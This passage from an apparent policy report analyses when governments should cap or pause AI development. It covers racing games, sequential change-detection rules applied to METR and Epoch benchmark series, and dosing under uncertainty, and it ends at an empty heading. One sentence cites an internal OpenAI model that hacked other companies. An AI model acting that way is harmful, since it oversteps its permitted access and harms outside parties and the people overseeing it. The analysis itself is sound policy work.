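None of the models above includes a rival that responds to what the leading company does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each decide when to stop advancing. Each earns more when it is ahead, but progress raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced company and disappears once both have stopped, so the model includes risk from advancing (step hazard) but not from staying at a level already reached (state hazard).

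If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends in time to limit the danger, though often later than a monopolist would stop. A company is willing to stop first because it knows its rival will see this and have reason to stop too. If the rival finds out only after a delay, the company that stops loses business in the meantime and remains exposed to the disaster. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both companies keep racing until disaster strikes.

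When each company trusts the other to act rationally, racing forever is an equilibrium only if detection is very slow. In the paper's numerical example, detection would have to take more than 15 periods on average, while a race leads to disaster after one period on average.

Distrust is a bigger problem. Suppose each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. If it takes three periods on average to detect that a rival has stopped, both companies could still agree to stop at the same time. If it takes one period, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each company prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop. If it takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow quickly. A partial improvement in monitoring can therefore make cooperation harder.

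A national speed limit reduces the danger only while the country's own companies lead. Gan's scenario gives the leader a fixed year before a rival catches up. The leader would have longer if the rival also slowed down, but if the rival sped up, a policy designed to take 30 months might not finish in time. Embedded auditors could help if a rival trusted their reports and received them quickly. Fudenberg and Koh do not compare a cap with a pause, because companies in their model either advance at a fixed speed or stop.

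### Capping growth or halting it

A cap is better than a pause when only larger systems can provide the missing information, as in the earlier example of a partial scale-up. A pause is more attractive when evidence or protection will come with time alone and existing systems are nearly harmless. Acemoglu and Lensman's example meets both conditions, and it begins with years of no adoption.

Gan compares the two approaches most directly. One rule slows development throughout by cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7% and raising safety research from 5% to 25%. The other pauses capability research for a year near the start and uses the freed compute for safety. Neither is clearly better. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, slowing throughout lowers the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and pausing lowers it by 21 to 68.

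How the company uses the time matters much more. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing throughout raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with dangerous systems. A year-long pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 percentage points, because the early systems are almost harmless and the company later uses its extra compute to pass through the dangerous levels faster. That benefit would disappear if catching up quickly were disproportionately dangerous.

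In the illustrative ladder, a pause averts 85% of the loss, whatever happens during it. In Gan's scenario, an early pause averts about 73% of the risk if the freed compute goes to productive safety research, but only about 6% if nobody learns anything. At 6%, a pause on the ladder would cost 200 to avert a loss of about 60, so it would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. A law that imposed a pause without requiring safety work could therefore lose most of the benefit.

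Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. Under Gan's standard assumptions, the best time is at the beginning. If development runs at full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and a pause that starts after month 16.7 increases the total risk even if all the freed research compute goes to safety. In Bostrom's basic model, the danger comes from launching the system, so researchers can safely study it for as long as they need once it is finished. They therefore disagree mainly about whether a company can keep a very capable system under control before releasing it. The internal OpenAI model that hacked other companies is evidence that unreleased systems can also be dangerous.

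Stronger systems might still make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects. When Gan assumes that this productivity triples during development and half of early safety knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to pause moves from the start to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. In this scenario, pausing nine months too early is a much smaller mistake than waiting until the system is already dangerous.

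The models also conflict over whether larger benefits justify more delay. Acemoglu and Lensman treat faster growth as a reason to wait, because society will still be there to enjoy the benefits later. In Bostrom's model, better lives after a successful launch are usually a reason to hurry, because many people now alive would otherwise die before benefiting. Better data on AI progress cannot resolve this conflict, so a government has to decide how to weigh the people who would die during a delay against those who would live after it.

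## When to escalate as signals accumulate

Officials will have to decide when to cap or pause AI development using evidence that arrives piece by piece, such as a monthly measure of how fast a company's models are improving. After each measurement, they can escalate or wait for the next one. Statisticians call this a stopping problem because the task is to decide when to stop observing and act.

The threshold probabilities on the illustrative ladder assume that the government decides only once. They are higher if it can wait for more evidence. Suppose auditors are already in place, the probability of the dangerous state is 12%, and the cap on scale-up is the only stricter option. Imposing the cap now lowers the expected total by 7 (12% of the 350 that it averts, minus the 35 that it adds). If the government instead waits a month for a test with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate,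 and imposes the cap only after a positive result, it lowers the expected total by about 27, provided the cap works as well a month later. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces what the cap averts by more than 60%.

If a month's delay loses 10% of the cap's effect, the government should act at once only when the probability is above about 26%, rather than 10%. If a month's delay loses half the effect, the threshold is about 13%. The threshold therefore depends on how quickly the situation gets worse as well as how bad it could become.

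### Rules for deciding when to stop

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for choosing between two fixed possibilities with as few observations as possible. After each observation, the analyst adds the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total. The analyst declares danger if the total reaches an upper boundary, declares safety if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. Let α be the chance of declaring danger in the safe state and β the chance of declaring safety in the dangerous state. The boundaries are then approximately

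upper = log((1 − β)/α), lower = log(β/(1 − α))

For example, a monthly indicator might have normally distributed noise and an average that is one standard deviation higher in the dangerous state. If α is 5% and β is 10%, the boundaries are about 2.9 and −2.3. The test takes 4.8 months on average in the dangerous state and 4.0 in the safe one, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes nine. No other test with those error rates needs fewer observations on average in either state.

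Wald's test assumes that the true state stays the same throughout. AI research might be unable to sustain its own acceleration today but able to next spring. If nobody stopped the test, a year of safe readings would take the running total to about −6, and evidence of a real change would first have to cancel that deficit.

E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, whose history *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) reviews. It follows the same running total but never lets it fall below zero:

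W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log likelihood ratio of reading n)

For a one-standard-deviation shift, the log of the likelihood ratio equals the reading minus 0.5, where the reading is measured in standard deviations above the safe average. The analyst adds each result to a running sum, which is reset to zero whenever it would turn negative. Readings of 0.3, 1.4, 0.9, −0.2 and 1.8 would take the sum to 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.6 and 1.9. The analyst raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen threshold.

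To use CUSUM, an analyst must know how readings behave before and after the change, but doesn't need to know how likely a change is at any given time. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that without that likelihood, the probability that an alarm is false has no clear definition. Statisticians instead use the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed.

They also need a measure of delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) notes that among rules with the same mean time to a false alarm, none has the shortest delay for every possible date of change. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed minimising the delay for the worst combination of change date and earlier readings. He showed that CUSUM comes close to this minimum when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it achieves the minimum exactly at any false-alarm rate, according to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown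 Duration* (2022). For CUSUM, Lorden's worst case is a change that begins just after reassuring readings have taken the sum back to zero. Moshe Pollak's less pessimistic criterion keeps the worst date but averages over the earlier readings.

Albert Shiryaev's rule, from the 1960s, does use a prior. Let *p* be the current probability that the dangerous state has begun and ρ the chance that it begins in any given month. Each month the analyst raises *p* to allow for a new start and then applies Bayes' rule to the latest reading:

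q = p + (1 − p)ρ

odds after the reading = q/(1 − q) × likelihood ratio

The alarm sounds when the resulting probability passes a threshold. According to *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), this rule has the shortest average delay among rules with the same limit on the probability of an alarm before the change, as that limit approaches zero.

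Shiryaev's rule fits the ladder most naturally, because each rung already has a threshold probability. However, the result depends on ρ, the monthly chance that the dangerous state begins, which nobody knows. If ρ is 0.5%, a government that starts at 2% and receives only uninformative readings will reach the cap's 10% threshold after 17 months and impose a cap simply because time has passed. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, quiet years instead lower the estimated probability of danger, because the danger is either present from the start or never arises.

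Analysts who do not want to choose ρ can use a variant called the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which sets ρ to zero and raises an alarm when the statistic R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × likelihood ratio is high enough. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) compares this rule with CUSUM, including in the case where the real change follows a long series of false alarms and monitoring restarts after each one. Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay in that case. The comparison does not account for any credibility lost through the false alarms.

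### How long detection takes

Lorden's work yields a simple approximation for CUSUM's delay:

delay ≈ log(mean time between false alarms) / information per observation

The information per observation is the average log likelihood ratio of a reading taken after the change. For normally distributed noise and a shift of δ standard deviations, it is δ²/2. With monthly readings, the approximate delays in months are as follows.

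| Size of shift | One false alarm a year | One in ten years | One in a hundred years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One standard deviation | 5.0 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Two standard deviations | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Because the formula is logarithmic, making false alarms ten times rarer always adds the same delay, which is 4.6 months for the smaller shift. Doubling the shift relative to the noise cuts every delay to a quarter. A government that wants faster warnings will therefore usually gain more from better measurement than from tolerating more false alarms.

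The formula overestimates the delays because the alarm height it assumes produces fewer false alarms than the target allows. For the smaller shift, a more accurate approximation by David Siegmund gives delays of about 2.7 and 6.4 months instead of 5.0 and 9.6. For the larger shift, it gives about 2.3 months instead of 2.4.

In Chan and colleagues' projection, software quality doubles nine times in about 17 months. A delay of 9.6 months would take up more than half of that time, although fewer than three of the doublings would have happened by then. The government would have between seven and eight months left to agree on a measure and put it into effect.

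Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the full shift appears at once. In the projection, progress speeds up gradually from about today's pace. Suppose the noise in a monthly measure of progress is as large as one month of normal progress. Even if analysts knew the shape of the acceleration in advance, a rule that allowed one false alarm in ten years would then raise the alarm about 14 months in. By then, progress would be three times as fast as today, and three and a half of the 17 months would remain.

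Accepting a false alarm every year would bring that warning forward by only about a month, because most of the evidence arrives late. Halving the noise would bring it forward by nearly three months. If the acceleration builds on itself, the case for better data is even stronger than the simple formula implies.

### A trigger for each rung

A government can run one cumulative sum and attach several triggers to it. It might accept a false alarm once a year for auditors, once in ten years for the cap and once in a hundred years for a pause. The triggers would be sums of about 2.5, 4.8 and 7.1. After a one-standard-deviation shift, auditors would arrive in around 5 months, the cap in 9.6 and the pause in 14.2. On Chan and colleagues' timetable, a pause that late would have less than three months to help.

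The ladder's threshold probabilities trigger responses earlier because they allow many false alarms when a rung does little harm relative to the loss it averts. From a starting probability of 2%, the likelihood ratio must reach 1.3 to justify auditors, 5.4 to justify the cap and 56 to justify a pause. If the log likelihood ratio rises by an average of 0.5 a month in the dangerous state, this would take about 0.6, 3.4 and 8.1 months. An official who insists on one false cap per decade is implicitly assuming that the cap does more harm, or that an explosion is less likely or less damaging, than the ladder's thresholds imply.

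Each trigger also needs a lower level of evidence at which the government steps back down. If the government lifted the cap as soon as the evidence fell below the level that had justified it, ordinary noise could make it impose and lift the cap repeatedly. The gap between the two levels should be wider for measures that are expensive to start or stop.

Later triggers are also harder to assess because a cap changes the data. If the cap works, models improve more slowly whether or not AI research could have sustained its own acceleration. A falling indicator would then show that the cap was limiting progress, but not that it was safe to lift. To decide whether to impose a pause, officials would need a measure that the cap does not directly affect, such as how much AI improves research productivity for a given amount of compute.

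Using several indicators can help or hurt, depending on how officials combine them. If each of Chan, Padarath and colleagues' 14 metrics had its own alarm that averaged one false alarm every ten years, and the errors were independent, a false alarm would occur about every eight and a half months. Raising the thresholds to restore the ten-year average would mean taking about 15 months to detect a one-standard-deviation shift in any single metric. Summing the evidence works much better. If two independent indicators each shifted by one standard deviation, the detection delay would fall from 9.6 months with one indicator to 4.8 with both.

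Nobody knows how large the shift will be. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) treats the distributions before and after the change as uncertain and minimizes the worst-case detection delay across all of them. For a shift in an average, this generally means designing for the smallest shift that matters. A sum designed for a shift of one standard deviation would take about 3.2 months to detect a shift of two, compared with 2.4 months for a sum designed for two. Designing for too large a shift is worse, because a sum designed for two standard deviations has no upward tendency when the true shift is one and reaches the trigger only by chance.

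### METR's time horizons

The best-known series on AI progress is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Its doubling time depends heavily on the start date used. In METR's January 2026 estimates, it was about 197 days using data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon multiplies by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year respectively.

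An acceleration would produce shorter doubling times in more recent data, but the three figures are not independent evidence. Each period contains the ones that start later, so the same recent models influence all three. An analyst who tries many starting dates and reports the most striking result will also find apparent breaks in noise. Officials can avoid this by fixing the monitoring rule's baseline and trigger before the new data arrive.

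Revisions are a more serious problem for a monthly trigger. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, even though the models had not changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. In March, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

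At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% downward revision removes about a month of progress, and GPT-5's revision adds about two months. Officials using a trigger designed to detect changes within a few months could easily mistake revisions of this size for real events. They would need to measure old and new models on the same version of the test, and keep each version's original results so that they could check what response the rule would have triggered at the time.

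The series can also no longer reliably measure the most capable models. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its chart ends at that limit with Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. The following month METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said the figures were not robust. A single reading near the limit could fit steady progress, a doubling of the pace or something much faster. A government that depended on this series would lose its warning system just as the models became more worrying.

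Other tests fail in the same way. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Progress on such a test appears to slow as models approach the maximum, regardless of how fast their abilities are improving, and a cumulative sum would count that slowdown as evidence against acceleration.

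The time-horizon scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. It estimates from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans take, rather than assuming a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but follows close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

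If ability grew steadily, a correctly estimated horizon would jump as models crossed that flat region, and a monitor might report an acceleration that had not happened. METR's published values mostly avoid this because METR assumes a straight line when estimating them. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, those values almost exactly match a general measure of ability on the tasks. The overall rise therefore remains after the reanalysis, but the claim that each value represents a length of human work is weaker for models whose horizons fall in the flat region.

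They also found that repeated runs of the same task provide less information than independent runs would. METR has each AI attempt a task several times. If the attempts were independent, the fitted model would predict that all of an AI's attempts on a task have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but this actually happens 83% of the time.

Correlation between months would be a bigger problem. If the error in each monthly reading had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, perhaps because the same tasks kept overstating the abilities of the same family of models, each reading would provide only a third as much information about a lasting shift, and the 9.6-month delay would grow to about 29 months. Analysts who ignored the correlation would keep the shorter delay but get far more false alarms than they intended.

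Statisticians have not agreed that the curve must keep rising. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning (working through a problem step by step before answering). It places the turning point for base models just after September 2024 and predicts that the one for reasoning will follow soon, after which progress would level off. That forecast follows largely from the assumption that no further breakthrough of similar size arrives. METR's series has reached its limit and cannot test the forecast, but other measures have not levelled off. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index reached 174 in November 2026, compared with 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023.

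### Epoch's break of April 2024

Epoch AI's index avoids METR's ceiling by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated in its newsletter that the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The earlier rate is less reliable because, as Epoch AI warns, scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the true earlier rate were 10 points a year, the acceleration would be 50% instead of about 90%. CUSUM has the same vulnerability because it assumes that the analyst knows how the series behaved before the change.

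Other calculations also show a change in 2024 but differ on its date and size. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's series and dated it to October 2024. A third calculation, by Epoch AI in September 2026, starts from the first reasoning models in September 2024 and shows straight-line growth of 14 points a year since then, against 6 for models without reasoning. A six-month disagreement about the date of a past break is large for a rule that is supposed to act within months.

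*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closest to testing an alarm. It develops a method for detecting accelerations, tries it on synthetic data and then applies it to the real record. The method finds the April 2024 break, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. This is just below the paper's twofold threshold for an acceleration, so a government with the same threshold would not have acted. The paper appeared about 20 months after the break. Analysts had most of the relevant scores as each model came out, but nobody was running a monthly alarm, so the 20 months do not measure how long detection would take.

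Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. It fits eight curves to each of four measures and judges them by how well they predict later data. Three of the measures (the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index) show strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predict these three best. Reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as the others.

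Several curves that keep getting steeper fit the data almost as well, so Epoch cannot determine the growth rate. This matters because a one-time invention could replace one straight line with a steeper one, while an intelligence explosion would keep making the line steeper. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is still speeding up.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual programming problems, and it shows no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not show up. The three measures that do accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

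Epoch notes that more frequent model releases can also look like faster progress when they are not, and it checks its findings against daily data that smooth out the gaps between releases. Carrying the latest score forward every day adds rows to the data but no new evidence, so a government that counted each row as an observation would be far too confident.

An industry total can accelerate even when no company does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Sales at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, so it could rise without either company speeding up.

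### A second break at Anthropic?

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled is also a claim about a break in the trend, in October 2025. Globaia reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's model scores rose by about 15 points a year before that date and 29 afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two rates. The interval excludes an unchanged pace, but its calculation treats the date of the break as known. If analysts choose a date because the data appear to bend there, the interval is too narrow.

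Epoch's index for the whole industry had no obvious second break up to September 2026. Part of the difference may come from unreleased systems. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, which gave METR nearly one new observation a month. As thezvi notes, data from public models alone could look like a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old pace. Reporting duties that cover internal models would therefore shorten the delay by supplying readings more often and before release.

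The estimate also depends on which models are included. When METR added other companies' models, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. According to Globaia, METR says this figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has since caught up, or too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

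Even if the change is real, it could be temporary. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump with Mythos Preview may have come from training a larger model with an unusually large amount of compute, and that later models could return to a slower pace. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the overall acceleration, which counts against this explanation but does not rule out a one-time gain of another kind. Globaia cites an analysis by Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman finding that a single jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does.

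If the present pace continues, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, a model by the AI Futures Project projects four to five years' worth. The difference would be obvious by the end of the year but small in the first few months. If progress on Epoch's index doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, scores would rise only 1.2 points a month faster, while the 90% interval for a single AI model's score can be 5 points wide, as it is for OpenAI's o1-mini.

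Detecting a change also doesn't show what caused it. The 2024 break, for example, roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. METR tried to separate the causes and attributed about 80% of the 2026 acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project's arithmetic implies that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

A trigger for the cap should follow this figure, which is much harder to measure every month than a benchmark score. A clearer sign, such as fully automated research, would avoid the attribution problem but could come too late. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation.

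## Uncertain effects and the strength of a response

Officials who decided to cap AI development would also have to choose how tight to make the cap, without knowing how well caps work or how much AI progress speeds up further progress. Central banks face a similar problem when they change interest rates, and economists have studied it since the 1960s. They found that uncertainty about a measure's effect is usually a reason to do less, but uncertainty about how a problem will grow can be a reason to do more. Their papers are about inflation and output, so applying the results to AI is an inference.

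### Doubt about the measure

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, examined how a policymaker should act when the effect of a policy is uncertain. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out the calculation. Let *x* be the gap between the current value of something, such as inflation, and the policymaker's target. Each unit of the measure closes the gap by *k* on average, but the true effect has a standard deviation of σ. If the policymaker applies *r* units and the loss is the square of whatever gap remains, then

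expected loss = (x − kr)² + σ²r² + a constant

The first term is the loss from missing the target on average. The second is the unpredictability that the policymaker adds by acting, and it grows with the dose. The constant covers outside shocks, which add the same expected loss whatever the policymaker does and so do not affect the dose. The expected loss is lowest when

r = (x/k) / (1 + v²)

When the effect of a response is certain, the best dose is x/k. When the effect is uncertain, the best dose depends on *v*, the standard deviation of the effect divided by its mean (σ/k). If *v* is 0.5, the best dose is 80% of x/k, and if *v* is 1, it is half of x/k. Economists call this reduction attenuation.

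For example, suppose AI progress is running at 28 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a government wants to slow it to 14. There is an equal chance that every unit of a cap lowers the pace by 2 points or that none has any effect, so the average effect per unit is 1 point and *v* is 1. With 14 units, the pace would either stay at 28 or fall to zero. Both outcomes miss the target by 14, so the expected loss is the same as with no cap. With 7 units, the pace would either stay at 28 or fall to 14.

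When a measure either works or does nothing, Brainard's dose is always just enough to close the gap if the measure works. A larger dose would not help if the measure failed and would overshoot if it succeeded.

Doubt about one measure is also a reason to add others. Suppose a second measure has the same average effect and the same *v*, but fails for unrelated reasons. If *v* is 1, the best plan uses each measure at a third of its certain-case dose, and the expected loss is a third lower than with one measure alone. A government might therefore do better to combine moderate limits on training runs and on the compute used for experiments than to rely on a strict limit on either.

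Central bankers took up Brainard's idea. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), Alan Blinder, a former central banker, described it as advice to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". He considered this extremely wise but admitted that the result was not robust. Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell's comparison with a doctor who, unsure how strong a medicine is, would start with a somewhat smaller dose.

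Powell's version also implies that the dose may change later. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the theory to decisions made over time and finds that policymakers should adjust gradually. In the AI example, the first 7 units would help show whether the cap works at all, and the government could then keep the cap or try something else.

### Doubt about the feedback

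The result can reverse when the uncertainty is about how the problem grows. Suppose a government can reduce a gap of size *x* by an amount *u*, at a cost of 2u². Whatever remains causes a loss now and again next period, after an uncertain growth factor has multiplied it. The growth factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of *s*. With squared losses, the expected total is

2u² + (x − u)² + (1 + s)(x − u)²

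The last term contains 1 + s because the average of a squared number equals its mean squared plus its variance. The best reduction is

u = x(2 + s)/(4 + s)

If the remaining gap will certainly stay the same size, *s* is 0 and the government should remove half of the original gap. If the remaining gap has an equal chance of vanishing or doubling, *s* is 1 and the best reduction rises to 0.60x. If it has an 80% chance of vanishing and a 20% chance of growing fivefold, *s* is 4 and the best reduction is 0.75x. The average growth is the same in all three cases. But harm grows with the square of the gap, so a fivefold gap is 25 times as harmful, which outweighs the greater chance that the gap will vanish.

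In this case, the government reduces its exposure to the uncertainty by doing more, because the uncertain number multiplies the part of the problem it leaves alone. Doing less reduces exposure in Brainard's problem, where the uncertain number multiplies the strength of the response.

A second chance to act weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the government could act again next period at the same cost, after seeing how much the gap had grown, the best initial reductions would be 0.45x, 0.54x and 0.68x.

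*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to a 1979 paper by Craine and lists later work that confirmed it in more complex models. One of those later papers, Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002), finds that a central bank may need to respond more aggressively when it doesn't know how persistent inflation is, because a strong response makes future inflation less uncertain. Uncertainty about the other parameters in the model weakens the response.

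Barlevy explains the exception with a model in which a fraction ρ of each disturbance carries over to the next period. The central bank must choose in advance what share of the previous disturbance to offset. Suppose ρ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. A share of 0.7 would miss ρ by 0.2 either way, but the error does about four times as much damage when ρ is 0.9, because disturbances then build up and last longer. The share that minimizes expected loss is therefore 0.82, well above the midpoint of 0.7.

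### Planning for the worst case

These calculations require probabilities, and officials may not be able to assign any to an unprecedented event. Robust control, a method from engineering that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent helped bring into economics, does not need them. Policymakers list the models of the world that they cannot rule out, then choose the policy whose largest expected loss across those models is smallest. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit for AI uses similar worst-case reasoning.

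In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) illustrates the method with a hiker who wakes up in a forest one mile from a straight road but has forgotten which direction it is in. Walking out a mile and then following a circle around the starting point would take up to 7.28 miles. The route with the best worst case reaches the road within 6.40 miles. The hiker knows every place the road could be, but economists have to decide which models count as possible. They often start with one model and include others that past data cannot easily distinguish from it.

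Early applications of robust control seemed to contradict Brainard. In *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, Giannoni (2002) studied a central bank that wants to stabilise inflation and output without moving interest rates too much. Two parameters could lie anywhere within two standard errors of their estimates. The robust rule generally responded more strongly to inflation and output than the rule that would be best if the parameters were known, because it had to work even when shocks had unusually large effects.

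Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, allowed for a wider range of errors in a two-equation model of the American economy. They too found that robust rules were more aggressive "in most (but not all) cases", though the details depended strongly on how they described the uncertainty.

Barlevy argues that the aggressive results came from the particular economic models in these papers, not from robust control itself. In Brainard's problem, robust control can produce even less action than Brainard's rule. If officials know the measure works but know only a range for its effect, the robust dose is the gap divided by the midpoint of that range. If the effect could be either positive or negative, the robust dose is zero.

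This can make policy change abruptly. In the earlier example, the gap is 14 points a year. If each unit of the cap lowers the pace of AI progress by somewhere between 0.1 and 1.9 points, the robust dose is 14 units, which reduces the largest possible gap only from 14 to 12.6. If the range is −0.1 to 2.1 instead, the robust dose is zero. A slight change in what officials consider possible moves them from the full dose to none, even though the cap's average effect may be the same.

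In the persistence example, where ρ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the robust choice is to offset 0.77 of the previous disturbance. That is more than the midpoint of 0.7 but less than the 0.82 that minimises expected loss when the two extremes are equally likely, so the worst-case criterion is not the reason for the strong response here either.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found both patterns in one estimated model of the American economy. Rules that guard against unspecified uncertainty were more aggressive than the ordinary optimal rule, while those that guard against errors in the model's dynamics were less aggressive. Doubt about how a problem develops is therefore not always a reason to do more. In later work on the inflation of the 1970s, they found that robust methods helped only when carefully tailored to the problem (Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, 2003).

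On the illustrative ladder, the worst case for every rung is the dangerous state, in which a pause has the lowest total (350). Robust control therefore recommends a pause, however improbable that state is. But if officials also cannot rule out that a pause would raise the remaining loss to 1,500, the worst case for a pause becomes 1,700. Robust control then recommends the cap, whose worst case is 490, so the recommendation depends on which possible outcomes officials include.

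Lars Svensson objects that robust control can let very unlikely models determine policy. Christopher Sims prefers that policymakers assign subjective probabilities and minimise expected loss. Barlevy replies that nobody can call the worst case unlikely without assigning it a probability, and concludes that the choice of criterion is a matter of taste. This conclusion does not settle whether avoiding the worst case is an ethical duty.

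Leonard Savage suggested the less pessimistic rule of minimising the largest possible regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the state that holds. On the original ladder, the cap's largest regret is 140, because a pause would have been that much better in the dangerous state. The pause's largest regret is 200, because it would be unnecessary in the safe state. Savage's rule therefore selects the cap without using any probabilities.

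### When both are uncertain

A government responding to AI self-acceleration would doubt both the measure and the feedback. The earlier example can include both if *u* is now the average reduction and the actual reduction varies around it, with a standard deviation of *v* times the average. If the two uncertainties are independent, the best choice is

u = x(2 + s) / (2 + (2 + s)(1 + v²))

| Doubt about the feedback | Effect of measure certain (v = 0) | v = 0.5 | v = 1 |
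|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (s = 0) | 0.50x | 0.44x | 0.33x |
| Moderate (s = 1) | 0.60x | 0.52x | 0.38x |
| Large (s = 4) | 0.75x | 0.63x | 0.43x |

In this example, the best dose always rises with doubt about the feedback and falls with doubt about the measure. If *v* is 1 or more, the best dose never exceeds the 0.50x that would be best if both were certain, however much doubt there is about the feedback.

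Both doubts are large for AI. The least precise of Ho and Whitfill's three estimates gives a 90% interval of 0.38 to 2.71 for *r*, the returns to research effort. In Chan and colleagues' model, with β held at 1.01, the pace of progress would then be 0.65 to 3.3 times its starting value after one doubling of software quality, and 0.4 to 11 times after two. This calculation assumes full automation and ignores uncertainty about β, but it suggests that an *s* of 1 or more is plausible.

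There are no comparable estimates of how well a cap would work. If it had an even chance of working or doing nothing, *v* would be 1. That assumption is not extreme for a limit on pretraining loss, because Kaplan warns that developers could build much better automated researchers without exceeding it. On these rough figures, the case for a smaller dose is at least as strong as the case for a larger one. Better evidence about the cap could change this. If *s* is 4, reducing *v* from 1 to 0.5 would raise the best dose from 0.43x to 0.63x.

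The strength of AI self-acceleration and the effectiveness of a limit on compute may both depend on whether AI experiments need ever more compute. If they do, self-acceleration is probably weak and the limit should work well. If they don't, self-acceleration could be strong and the limit could have little effect, so the limit would be most likely to fail when the government most needed it.

Suppose the remaining gap is equally likely to double or vanish, and a limit on compute is equally likely to have twice its average effect or none. If the two are unrelated, the best average reduction is 0.38x. It falls to 0.25x if the limit works only when the gap would vanish anyway, and rises to 0.42x if the limit works only when the gap would double. This favours measures that would still slow research if software were driving the acceleration. For example, officials might restrict how many AI systems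 a company can use as researchers, as well as the size of its training runs.

### Squared losses and separate rungs

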